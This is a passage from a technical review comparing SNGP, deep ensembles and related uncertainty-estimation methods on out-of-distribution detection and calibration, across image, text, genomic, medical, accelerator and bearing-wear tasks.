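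The evidence for the pattern is also limited, because SVHN is the only far dataset on which the paper reports results for ensembles. Liu and colleagues also tested single networks, trained on CIFAR-10, with random noise and photographs of textures. SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.981 to 0.999 on noise and from 0.902 to 0.959 on textures, which supports the part of the pattern about the layer.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the SNGP results of two research groups differ by 0.020, as noted earlier. That is larger than the layer's gain of 0.014 on this test, so the gain could disappear with another training recipe. The gain of 0.047 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN is less likely to disappear.

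IsoMax+, another method that needs only one pass, classifies an input by the distance between its representation and a learned prototype for each class. It scored 0.918 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, higher than SNGP and even the dense ensemble. But its ECE was 0.525, because its probabilities were far too low for an accuracy of 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, it was worse than the ordinary dense network at both detection tasks.

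### Chatbot queries and bacterial DNA

For the CLINC task, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a public pretrained BERT checkpoint on queries for 150 services and tested whether it could detect 1,500 queries that belonged to none of them. They applied spectral normalization only to one dense layer after the Transformer. They left the Transformer layers unconstrained because they found that pretraining already preserved distances well and that more regularization might harm accuracy and calibration.

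The genomic task is to detect newly discovered bacteria. It uses a small convolutional network and five-member ensembles. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 OOD sequences at random and paired them with an equal number of in-distribution ones.

The table also includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and the AUPR averages it over thresholds from strict to loose.

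| Task and score | Dense | SNGP | Dense ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| CLINC, AUPR | 0.757 | 0.880 | 0.862 | 0.910 |
| Genomic sequences, AUROC | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Genomic sequences, AUPR | 0.609 | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.656 |

On both tasks, one SNGP network detected OOD inputs about as well as a whole ensemble of dense networks, which is the strongest case for the layer as a lower-compute substitute for an ensemble. Combining SNGP with ensembling improved detection further. On CLINC, the gain is clearer in the AUPR, which rose from 0.880 to 0.910, than in the AUROC, which was already close to 1.

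Newly discovered bacteria are near-OOD inputs for a network trained on other bacteria, yet SNGP and ensembling each raised the AUROC by about 0.03. The contrast between near and far inputs in the CIFAR tests does not appear here, so it may be specific to those tests.

None of the four combinations reliably detects new bacteria. Even the SNGP ensemble orders about three in ten pairs wrongly. Liu and colleagues note that 60% to 80% of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes, so a laboratory that relied on this score would miss many unknown sequences or reject many known ones.

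### The choice of OOD score

The maximum softmax probability is only an indirect test of the posterior variance, because it depends on both the logits and the variance. Suppose input A has a binary logit of 1 and no variance, while input B has a logit of 4 and a variance of 38. The mean-field softmax divides B's logit by 3.99, so both inputs get a confidence of 0.73. The score does not show whether a prediction is close to the decision boundary or is one whose confidence the variance has reduced. In an SNGP ensemble, disagreement between the members also lowers the confidence.

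SNGP's output layer also changes the logits, which stay bounded and tend toward zero away from the data. This alone can lower the confidence there, so a higher AUROC for SNGP doesn't show that the improvement came from its variance.

Liu and colleagues compared the maximum probability with three other scores. The Dempster–Shafer score uses the size of the logits. With K classes and logits g₁ to g_K, it is

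u(x) = K / (K + Σₖ exp(gₖ))

With ten classes and all logits at zero, u is 0.5. If one logit rises to 5, u falls to 0.06. If all ten rise to 5, u falls to 0.007, even though the maximum softmax probability is then only 0.1. The score suits a GP layer because its mean logits return to zero far from the data, so u is close to 0.5 there. But the formula has no separate term for the variance.

The other two scores use the hidden representation h(x) instead of the output. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h(x) is from the nearest class mean, scaled by a covariance matrix shared across classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts from this the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all training examples, so features common to every class count for less.

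| Test | Network | Maximum probability | Dempster–Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Dense | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| | SNGP | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | Dense | 0.799 | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.755 |
| | SNGP | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Dense | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| | SNGP | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.742 | 0.899 |
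| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Dense | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| | SNGP | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.576 | 0.804 |

The choice of score affects out-of-distribution detection more than the choice of network does. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, SNGP's AUROC ranges from 0.533, close to chance, to 0.894, depending on the score. Applying the Dempster–Shafer score to an ordinary dense network raises its AUROC from 0.799 to 0.841, close to the 0.846 that SNGP reaches with the maximum probability. Changing only the score therefore achieves most of the layer's largest gain in the CIFAR comparison.

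When both networks use the Dempster–Shafer score, SNGP still does better than the dense network on far inputs, by 0.028 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 when trained on CIFAR-100. On near inputs, the ranking depends on the training set, and SNGP does worse than the dense network when trained on CIFAR-100 (0.784 compared with 0.804).

The Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on SNGP, which is surprising because SNGP is supposed to make distances between representations more meaningful. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with a GP layer retain background features, which carry little information about the class but add to the raw distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of their influence and restores most of the lost AUROC. Alternatively, distances in these networks may be informative at the scale of the RBF kernel but not follow one normal distribution per class.

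None of the four scores is the posterior variance itself. A direct test would rank inputs by variance alone and compare that ranking with one based on the same network's logits.

### Calibration in the 2022 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested calibration under changed conditions on test images corrupted in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and pixelation, each at five strengths. The labels stay the same, so a well-calibrated network should become less confident as its accuracy falls. The table gives the ECE. The CLINC figures cover in-scope and out-of-scope queries together.

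| Test data | Dense | SNGP | Dense ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| ImageNet | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| CLINC | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
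| Genomic sequences | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.049 |

The benefit of combining the layer with an ensemble is clearest on corrupted CIFAR-10. The dense network's accuracy there was 79.0% and its ECE was 0.153, so its average confidence may have been as high as 94%. SNGP and ensembling each reduced the ECE by more than a third, and together they reduced it to 0.042.

On CIFAR-100, the Gaussian process output layer accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. A single SNGP network had an expected calibration error of 0.060 on corrupted images, less than half that of an ensemble of ten networks with dense output layers. Ensembling SNGP networks did not lower this error.

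On ImageNet and genomic sequences, ensembling made SNGP's calibration worse, probably because of the underconfidence described in the previous section. On genomic sequences, the SNGP ensemble's ECE was no better than that of a single dense network.

Tuning may explain where the two reversals occurred. Liu and colleagues chose a separate kernel amplitude for the CIFAR ensembles, 30 instead of 20 for CIFAR-10 and 5 instead of 7.5 for CIFAR-100. They list only one amplitude for each of the other three tasks, which include both reversals. The evidence is weak, however, because ECE also fell on CLINC, for which they list no separate ensemble amplitude, and because the CIFAR-10 amplitude went up, whereas a correction for underconfidence would normally reduce it.

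The SNGP ensemble did better on NLL, with the lowest value of the four combinations on every dataset. On ImageNet, NLL fell from 0.93 for one SNGP network to 0.851 for the ensemble, and on genomic sequences from 0.417 to 0.357. The ensemble's probabilities were thus better overall, even though they were too low on average. Tuning after pooling could correct this.

On uncorrupted images, chatbot queries and genomic sequences, the dense ensemble always had a lower NLL than a single SNGP network, partly because ensembling raised accuracy. SNGP had the lower NLL on corrupted images from both CIFAR datasets (1.919 compared with 2.078 on CIFAR-100), but the dense ensemble was clearly better on corrupted ImageNet (2.82 compared with 3.03).

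The comparison of single networks favors SNGP in one respect, because SNGP has a tuned kernel amplitude that adjusts its confidence and the dense network has no such setting. Temperature scaling would have provided one, but the paper's baselines do not include a dense network with it. Some of SNGP's advantage on data similar to the training set may therefore come from tuning the amplitude. A constant temperature is less likely to explain the results on corrupted images, because the right temperature changes with the severity of the corruption.

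Data augmentation can also matter more than a GP output layer or ensembling. On corrupted CIFAR-10, a single dense network trained with AugMix had an ECE of 0.035 and an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 0.042 and 81.1% for the SNGP ensemble. AugMix trains on altered images, so corrupted test images differ less from the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-100, however, the dense network with AugMix had an ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.064 for SNGP with AugMix.

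Two later papers report better calibration from related methods. Mucsányi and colleagues report that their replacement for the softmax produced better uncertainty estimates than sampling for SNGP and two other methods. This improvement may not change how SNGP ranks against ensembles. Mahfoozi and colleagues report that their attention method improves calibration on image and text classification and on corrupted CIFAR-10, with competitive accuracy. The method's data points are the tokens of one input rather than the training examples, so these results are not direct evidence that a random-feature output layer improves calibration.

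### Biomedical images

*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, February 2026) found much larger gains than the 2022 paper. Meleti and Nirschl trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, each on images of either white blood cells or brain tissue with amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. They compared a dense network, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, and SNGP, again using the maximum softmax probability as the score. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over ten seeds with samples of 1,000 images.

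| Training data | OOD data | Dense | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Plaques, Wong dataset | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Plaques, Tang dataset | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue, 2016 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.971 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue, 2018 | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
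| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Plaques, Wong dataset | Plaques, Tang dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Plaques, Wong dataset | Colorectal tissue, 2016 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.879 |
| Plaques, Wong dataset | Colorectal tissue, 2018 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Plaques, Wong dataset | Blood cells, Jung dataset | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |
| Plaques, Wong dataset | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |
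| Plaques, Wong dataset | Blood cells, Acevedo dataset | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.905 |

Averaged over the six OOD sets, SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.99 for the blood-cell networks and from 0.65 to 0.82 for the plaque networks. Much of the difference from the CIFAR results comes from the weak dense baseline. The dense blood-cell network's AUROC of 0.386 on heart tissue means that it was usually more confident on those images than on the blood cells it had learned to classify. The dense networks in the 2022 paper never fell below 0.64. The biomedical study therefore shows that the layer can prevent a severe failure, but not that it would help as much when a dense network already detects most OOD images.

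SNGP failed on the two plaque datasets, where its AUROC of 0.448 was slightly worse than the dense network's. Meleti and Nirschl attribute the failure to the similarity of the datasets, which share a task and class labels. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections using features from a pretrained network. The distance was 57 for this pair and more than 200 for every other pair.

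An AUROC near 0.5 is not necessarily a failure here. If the plaque classifier is accurate on the second dataset, its confidence should not drop there. Conversely, the score of 0.981 on blood cells from another laboratory could mean many false alarms if the classifier is accurate on those images. The study reports accuracy only for the datasets used in training, so readers can't check either possibility. It also doesn't test new classes in images otherwise similar to the training data, as benchmarks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do.

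The calibration results on test images from the training datasets are uninformative because all the networks were at least 98% accurate, which left almost nothing to improve. SNGP had an ECE of 0.003 on blood cells and 0.005 on plaques, compared with 0.004 and 0.006 for the dense network.

The measured prediction times support the claim that the layer adds little computation. SNGP took 6% to 12% longer per image than the dense network, while ten passes with dropout took six to eight times as long. SNGP's overhead exceeds the 0.2% estimated for BERT, probably because ResNet-18 needs far less computation. Dropout barely improved detection in most of the tests. Meleti and Nirschl did not include a deep ensemble, so the study can't show whether several dense networks would have avoided the same failures.

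### Vision transformers and unseen classes

In the *URL* benchmark, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) compared eleven methods, including SNGP, on ResNet-50 and ViT-Medium, a vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens. They started from pretrained ImageNet checkpoints, then applied the networks, without further training, to images of birds, cars and products from classes absent from ImageNet training.

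Because the classes are new, a network's class predictions cannot be right or wrong in the usual way. The benchmark judges the hidden representation instead:

1. Compute the representation and uncertainty of every test image.
2. Find each image's nearest neighbor among the other test images.
3. Count the representation as correct if the neighbor has the same class.
4. Compute the probability that an incorrect representation has a higher uncertainty than a correct one.

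The last step gives an AUROC. The two best methods averaged 0.569 and 0.568, so SNGP averaged at most 0.568. For comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on the new classes reached 0.68. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no method yet gives uncertainty estimates that transfer well to new datasets.

SNGP did relatively well on the vision transformer. Kirchhof and colleagues count it among the methods that model the variance directly, and report that these seemed to have an advantage there. The stronger of these methods was a network trained to predict its own loss. Overall, methods that used ImageNet class probabilities did worse than those that estimated the loss or the uncertainty of the representation. SNGP's score in this benchmark was the entropy of its class probabilities, which again combines the logits and the variance.

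This task is different from OOD detection and harder. All the test images are OOD, so a model that recognized them all as unfamiliar would still score 0.5 if it gave them all the same uncertainty. A variance that grows with distance from the ImageNet training data gives little information about which bird is hard to match with another of its species.

Kirchhof and colleagues also found that ensembles failed to give transferable uncertainty estimates. But to save computation, they built each ensemble from several output heads on one shared network. These heads all use the same hidden representation, so the result doesn't apply to deep ensembles whose members are trained separately.

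### Ensembles scored by disagreement

The 2022 comparison found that ensembling dense networks hardly helped on far OOD inputs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on ImageNet, comparing many uncertainty methods with ResNet-50 networks and averaging over three runs. Their far OOD inputs were photographs of textures and of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. Deep ensembles and CreRL were among the methods that clearly outperformed a single network. CreRL represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one.

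The two papers' results could differ because they scored inputs differently. Hofman and colleagues ranked inputs by each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which for an ensemble depends on differences between the members. Liu and colleagues ranked them by the confidence of the averaged prediction, which mixes disagreement between members with ambiguity. An ensemble can produce the same average whether or not its members agree, so a test based on confidence can miss information that a dense ensemble already has.

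The datasets and architectures also differ, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the score. Still, they weaken the conclusion that an ensemble needs a GP layer to detect far inputs. A fair comparison would use the same images and score a dense ensemble by its between-member variance and an SNGP ensemble by its total variance. *probly* mainly discusses results for ensembles, sets of distributions and evidential networks, and does not rank SNGP.

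The best method for OOD detection can also differ from the best method for predicting errors. In a second ImageNet test, Hofman and colleagues let each model reject its most uncertain test images and measured its accuracy on the rest. The single network was highly competitive, although it had performed clearly worse on far OOD inputs. On familiar data, its class probabilities already identify many of its errors, so a variance meant to flag unfamiliar inputs adds little.

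A third test used uncertainty to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label. Ensembles did best, mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen images, they matched a single network that selected images by the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Two single-network methods described earlier, DUQ and variational last layers, came close to the ensembles. Total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for choosing images. On tabular data, most methods did worse than a single network with randomly chosen examples, and Hofman and colleagues warn that rankings can change considerably between datasets.

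## Whether the variance tracks ambiguous and hard inputs

The benchmarks described so far mostly test whether a model detects inputs from outside the training distribution, but predictions can also fail on inputs from within it. A prediction may be doubtful because the input is far from the training data, because its label is ambiguous, or because the model is wrong in a region that the data cover well. Distance awareness concerns only the first case. How the posterior variance behaves in the other two depends on the precision matrix.

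### What the formula can register

With prior precision 1 and a feature vector of length 1, the posterior variance in one direction of feature space is 1/(1 + Σᵢ wᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples in that direction. The weight wᵢ is 1 in the unweighted formula and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the Laplace formula for classification.

Suppose a clear region and an ambiguous region each contain 50 training examples. The clear region includes a small subgroup that the hidden layers do not separate from the rest. The network gives this subgroup a probability of 0.99, although the correct value is 0.70.

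| Input | Predicted probability | Unweighted variance | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear region | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous region | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Misjudged subgroup | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Far from the data | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unweighted variance depends only on where the training representations lie. Flipping half the labels would leave it unchanged if the hidden layers stayed the same. But labels shape the hidden layers during training, so label noise can affect the variance indirectly.

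With weights, the logit variance in the ambiguous region is about a ninth of that in the clear region, but the predicted probability varies more in the ambiguous region. The standard deviation of a predicted probability is roughly p(1 − p) times that of the logit, which gives 0.07 in the ambiguous region and 0.008 in the clear one.

Neither formula distinguishes the misjudged subgroup from its surroundings, because the hidden layers have already merged the two.

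In regression, the correct weight is the inverse of the noise variance, so noise has the opposite effect. Fifty examples with a noise variance of 0.1 reduce the posterior variance to 0.002, while fifty with a noise variance of 2 reduce it only to 0.04. A layer that assumes the same noise everywhere would give both sets the same posterior variance.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Real datasets cannot show whether a variance is right, because no one knows the correct uncertainty for each input. Wizgall and colleagues, whose experiment on spectral normalization appears in an earlier section, construct tasks in which they can calculate it:

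1. They take the input columns of a real table and discard its targets.
2. They draw a random function from a known prior distribution.
3. They compute the function's values at the training inputs and add normal noise with a known variance at each input.
4. They condition the same prior on these noisy targets and draw 1,000 functions from the result. These are functions that remain plausible given the training data.
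5. They train each method on the same targets and compare its uncertainty with the spread of the plausible functions and with its own expected error.

The fourth step uses the same prior that generated the data, so the reference distribution is correct apart from numerical error. The typical sampling error in the variance is about 5%.

Their main target for epistemic uncertainty is the posterior excess risk. This is the squared error to expect from a prediction, beyond the error due to noise:

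excess risk(x) = s_ref²(x) + (ŷ(x) − m_ref(x))²

Here m_ref and s_ref² are the mean and variance of the plausible functions at x, and ŷ is the method's prediction. Suppose the plausible functions have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04, and a network predicts 1.3. The excess risk is 0.04 + (1.3 − 1.0)² = 0.13. A layer that reported a variance of 0.04 would match the reference variance but leave out more than two thirds of the excess risk. The second term therefore captures the error of models that are wrong where data are plentiful.

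The benchmark uses 13 datasets and three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks. In each task, the noise is constant, rises smoothly, peaks in two regions or jumps at a boundary. The training inputs either cover the whole range or leave out the outermost fifth of the data. These choices give 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The 17 methods include linear models, Gaussian processes, boosted trees, deep ensembles and single-network methods.

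In the SNGP version, a second linear output on h predicts the logarithm of the noise variance. The layer weights each training example by the inverse of the predicted variance, as the regression formula requires. Wizgall and colleagues built this version for the benchmark because previously published versions of SNGP with input-dependent noise were only for classification.

### SNGP against deep kernel learning and ensembles

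Rank correlations for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across all methods. SNGP with the noise output and a variational GP on the raw inputs agreed best with the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, ahead of the deep ensembles.

Spectral normalization is only one possible reason why SNGP tracked the excess risk much better than deep kernel learning (0.65 compared with 0.38). The deep kernel model assumes a single noise variance for all inputs, so its posterior variance cannot rise where noisy targets provide less information. It also reduces each input to between two and eight features, which may encourage feature collapse.

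The comparison with ensembles partly reflects sampling noise. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that computing a variance from ten draws limits the rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 draws. Their ensembles had ten members, while Monte Carlo dropout had 128 passes. SNGP computes its variance from a formula, so it has no such limit. This is a practical advantage, because few users could train 128 networks, but it doesn't show that disagreement between members is the wrong quantity to measure.

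Every method's variance, including SNGP's, tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than it tracked the excess risk, which is the squared error relative to the function that generated the data. All the methods tracked the excess risk only weakly. Their variances therefore mainly indicate how little the data determine the answer, and are less useful for finding inputs where the trained model is wrong.

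The benchmark also measures how well methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. SNGP's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the deep ensemble. Some correlation is expected, because noisy targets leave the function less certain. The true noise and the variance of the plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42, so SNGP's figure was slightly too high and the ensemble's slightly too low.

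These results cover only regression, so they do not test the classification weights, which lower the variance in ambiguous regions. Wizgall and colleagues also tuned each method on the likelihood computed from its total variance, which does not favor a correct split between noise and epistemic uncertainty.

### When distance does not reveal the difference

In a further test on real wines, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and ranked test wines by epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched by distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

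| Score | All wines | Wines matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP with noise output | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Mahalanobis distance between inputs | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colors | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, SNGP was slightly better than the ensemble, but a simple distance measure did as well as either. After matching, SNGP was close to chance because its variance hardly changed between the two colors. Disagreement among the ensemble's members still rose on red wines, which combine familiar measurements in unfamiliar ways. The classifier could still separate the two colors easily.

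This is the most direct comparison of SNGP's variance with ensemble disagreement in the studies covered here, although it uses only one pair of datasets. It suggests that the two measures detect different problems, which is a reason to combine them. But the ensemble misordered a third of the matched pairs, and the benchmark did not include an ensemble of SNGP models.

### A noise term in the logits

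For classification, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, add label noise to the model directly. Their method, heteroscedastic SNGP or HetSNGP, adds an input-dependent random term to the logits of the random-feature layer:

u(x) = g(x) + d(x) ⊙ ε + V(x)η

The vector g(x) contains the K logits, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and the entries of ε and η are independent standard normal variables. The learned vector d(x) sets the separate noise for each class, and the K × R matrix V(x) correlates the noise across classes. The label is the class with the largest entry of u.

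A small R limits the size of the noise model. With 1,000 classes, a full noise covariance would have a million entries for every input, while d and V together have 16,000 when R = 15. Fortuin and colleagues compute both from h with a linear layer, and use a version with fewer parameters when there are very many classes.

Correlated noise can represent confusion between particular classes. Suppose a photograph has logits of 3 for one dog breed, 2 for another and −2 for truck. If V has the single column (1.5, −1.5, 0) and d is zero, the difference between the two breeds' logits is 1 + 3η, so the second breed has the largest logit 37% of the time and truck never does. A larger shared variance in the mean-field softmax would instead move probability toward both the second breed and truck.

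The model has no exact solution, so training and prediction proceed as follows:

1. During training, the program draws ε and η, adds the noise to the logits and applies a softmax with a temperature. Gradient descent updates the hidden layers, the output weights β, and the layers that compute d and V.
2. In the last epoch, the program builds a precision matrix for each class with the usual weights p(1 − p).
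3. For a new input, the program draws β from its posterior as well as ε and η, applies the softmax, and averages the probabilities over many draws.

The total variance of a class's logit is the layer's posterior variance plus the variance of the noise term. The noise term should dominate near the training data, where the posterior variance should be small, and the posterior variance should dominate far from the data. This isn't guaranteed, because d and V are linear functions of h and can take any size on unfamiliar inputs.

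### Results for HetSNGP and its ensemble

On an artificial problem with three noisy circular classes, modeling the noise improved accuracy. HetSNGP reached 86.7%, compared with 85.5% for both SNGP and a dense network. A dense network with the noise term but no GP layer reached 86.8%, so the GP layer did not improve accuracy here.

The ImageNet results include single networks, averaged over ten runs, and one ensemble of four networks for each method. These figures come from the paper's first version, dated October 2021.

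| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL | NLL, corrupted | ECE | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75.9% | 41.9% | 0.952 | 3.078 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Dense with noise | 77.1% | 42.4% | 0.912 | 3.200 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| SNGP | 75.7% | 42.0% | 0.947 | 2.970 | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| HetSNGP | 76.9% | 42.8% | 0.927 | 2.997 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| Dense ensemble | 77.9% | 44.9% | 0.857 | 2.82 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
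| Dense ensemble with noise | 79.5% | 44.9% | 0.790 | 2.93 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| SNGP ensemble | 78.1% | 44.9% | 0.851 | 2.77 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| HetSNGP ensemble | 79.7% | 45.8% | 0.798 | 2.75 | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Adding the noise term to a single SNGP network raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. It also raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.033, the same as the dense network's, so modeling label noise doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

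In the ensembles, each component helps roughly where the theory predicts. On ordinary images, the noise term provides most of the improvement, and the dense ensemble with noise has the lowest NLL. On corrupted images, adding the GP layer to that ensemble lowers the NLL from 2.93 to 2.75. The HetSNGP ensemble does best on all three corrupted-image measures, but its lead in ECE is only 0.003.

Each ensemble was trained only once, so the table cannot show how much the results vary between runs. The dense and SNGP ensemble figures match those that Liu and colleagues later published, so they probably come from the same models and are not an independent replication.

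The CIFAR-100 results provide little evidence that these methods detect OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, all methods had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51, and HetSNGP scored 0.525 on photographs of places. Liu and colleagues reported about 0.80 for the same CIFAR pair with similarly accurate networks. Scores this close to chance suggest a different or faulty scoring procedure, so these tests are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

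Fortuin and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes. HetSNGP had the highest accuracy on every shifted test set. On corrupted ImageNet images, for example, it reached 61.3%, compared with 60.3% for the dense model. However, sampling β from its posterior made the models underfit, so the researchers used the single best estimate of β instead. They also left out spectral normalization. The models didn't use the posterior variance, so these gains aren't evidence that it helps.

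### Stability in a particle accelerator

El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, predict whether simulated particles in the Large Hadron Collider stay in the machine for a set number of turns. Labels are hard to predict at the chaotic boundary between the stable and unstable regions, so a good model should be uncertain there and confident elsewhere.

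Their method is a version of HetSNGP that learns its prior variances during training. Each class has its own prior variance for β, and each noise term also has a variance. The program draws 2,048 sets of output weights and noise terms from their priors, computes the likelihood of the labels under each draw, and adjusts the network and the prior variances to raise the average likelihood. It then holds the network fixed, finds the most probable output weights and noise terms, and applies a Laplace approximation.

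This saves a separate search for the kernel amplitude, but the average likelihood is hard to estimate. In a batch of 512 particles, a draw that raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.05 per particle has a total likelihood about 10¹¹ times higher, so a few draws can determine almost the whole update.

The training set contains about 1.07 million particles and the test set about 132,000. The networks gave these results:

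| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 96.1% | 0.020 |
| DDU | 97.0% | 0.016 |
| HetSNGP with learned variances | 96.8% | 0.019 |

El-Bachir and colleagues trained each model once, so small differences may be due to chance. They lacked the resources to train a deep ensemble. The HetSNGP variant reached its best result after 39 epochs, compared with 114 for the network used by the other two methods.

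The claim that uncertainty concentrates at the boundary is based on maps of three accelerator configurations. El-Bachir and colleagues report that HetSNGP behaved as expected, but that DDU was more uncertain in the stable region than in the unstable region for two of the configurations. However, DDU's density score measures unfamiliarity, while its softmax entropy measures ambiguity. Low density in the stable region is therefore not an error if the training data are sparse there.

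For HetSNGP, the maps show the predictive variance divided by its maximum, 0.25. This variance is measured on the probability scale, where it tends to peak near p = 0.5 for any classifier, and it also includes the noise term. High values at the boundary therefore show that the class probabilities are sensible, but not that the GP layer's posterior variance is high there.

### Bearing wear with ensembles of up to 30 networks

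In *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, Razzaq and Zhao (2026) use regression to predict the wear of rolling bearings from vibration signals. They train SNGP with an additional loss that penalizes predictions inconsistent with a physical model of wear. They compare it with ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 networks, also trained with physical constraints.

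They write the kernel as exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), so the length scale is 1/√(2γ) and shrinks as γ grows. The table gives the mean squared error on one bearing from the training set and one unseen bearing. The last column gives their distance-awareness coefficient, a measure based on the Pearson correlation, for the unseen bearing.

| Model | Error, training bearing | Error, unseen bearing | Coefficient |
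|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, γ = 0.5 (length scale 1.00) | 0.0066 | 0.0129 | 0.33 |
| SNGP, γ = 1 (length scale 0.71) | 0.0031 | 0.0116 | 0.41 |
| SNGP, γ = 2 (length scale 0.50) | 0.0021 | 0.0206 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 | – |
| Ensemble of 20 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 | – |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | – |

Shortening the length scale steadily reduced SNGP's error on the training bearing. On the unseen bearing, the shortest length scale gave the highest squared error but the lowest absolute error, which suggests a few large mistakes. The length scale therefore mattered here, unlike in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

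On the unseen bearing, even the least accurate ensemble had less than a fifth of the error of the best SNGP model. Adding members did not consistently improve the ensembles' predictions.

Razzaq and Zhao describe the ensembles as lacking distance awareness and leave their coefficients blank. They could have calculated comparable figures, because an ensemble also gives a variance for every input. They also leave the coefficient blank for SNGP without spectral normalization, then conclude that normalization alone makes distance awareness possible. The missing values do not support either conclusion.

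Their robustness test raises a similar problem. They perturbed the inputs from the unseen bearing to increase the prediction error, with perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 1. SNGP's variance did not grow substantially, which they interpret as stability. But a distance-aware variance should grow if the larger perturbations move an input away from the training data.

The four evaluation metrics measure prediction error and the distance coefficient, but not coverage, which is how often the true wear lies within the plotted bands of two standard deviations. Someone planning maintenance would need that figure to decide how long a bearing can safely stay in use.

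### Using the variance to make decisions

The best score to use depends on the decision it informs. In selective prediction, a model refers its least reliable cases to a person. Ranking the inputs in the first table by weighted variance would send the clear region (0.67) to a person before the ambiguous one (0.07), although predictions in the ambiguous region are wrong half the time. The softened class probability ranks them better because it reflects both ambiguity and distance.

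Active learning aims instead to choose which examples to label next. One more label far from the data would reduce the posterior variance there from 1.00 to 0.80, while one more in the ambiguous region would reduce the variance there by only 0.001. A rule that selects inputs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 would rank the two inputs as equally useful.

Ranking inputs by posterior variance alone avoids the ambiguous region but still places the clear region too high. Multiplying the variance by p(1 − p) better approximates how much the model would learn from a new label. This product is 0.25 far from the data, 0.019 in the ambiguous region and 0.007 in the clear one. The layer already supplies both factors, so the product is easy to compute.

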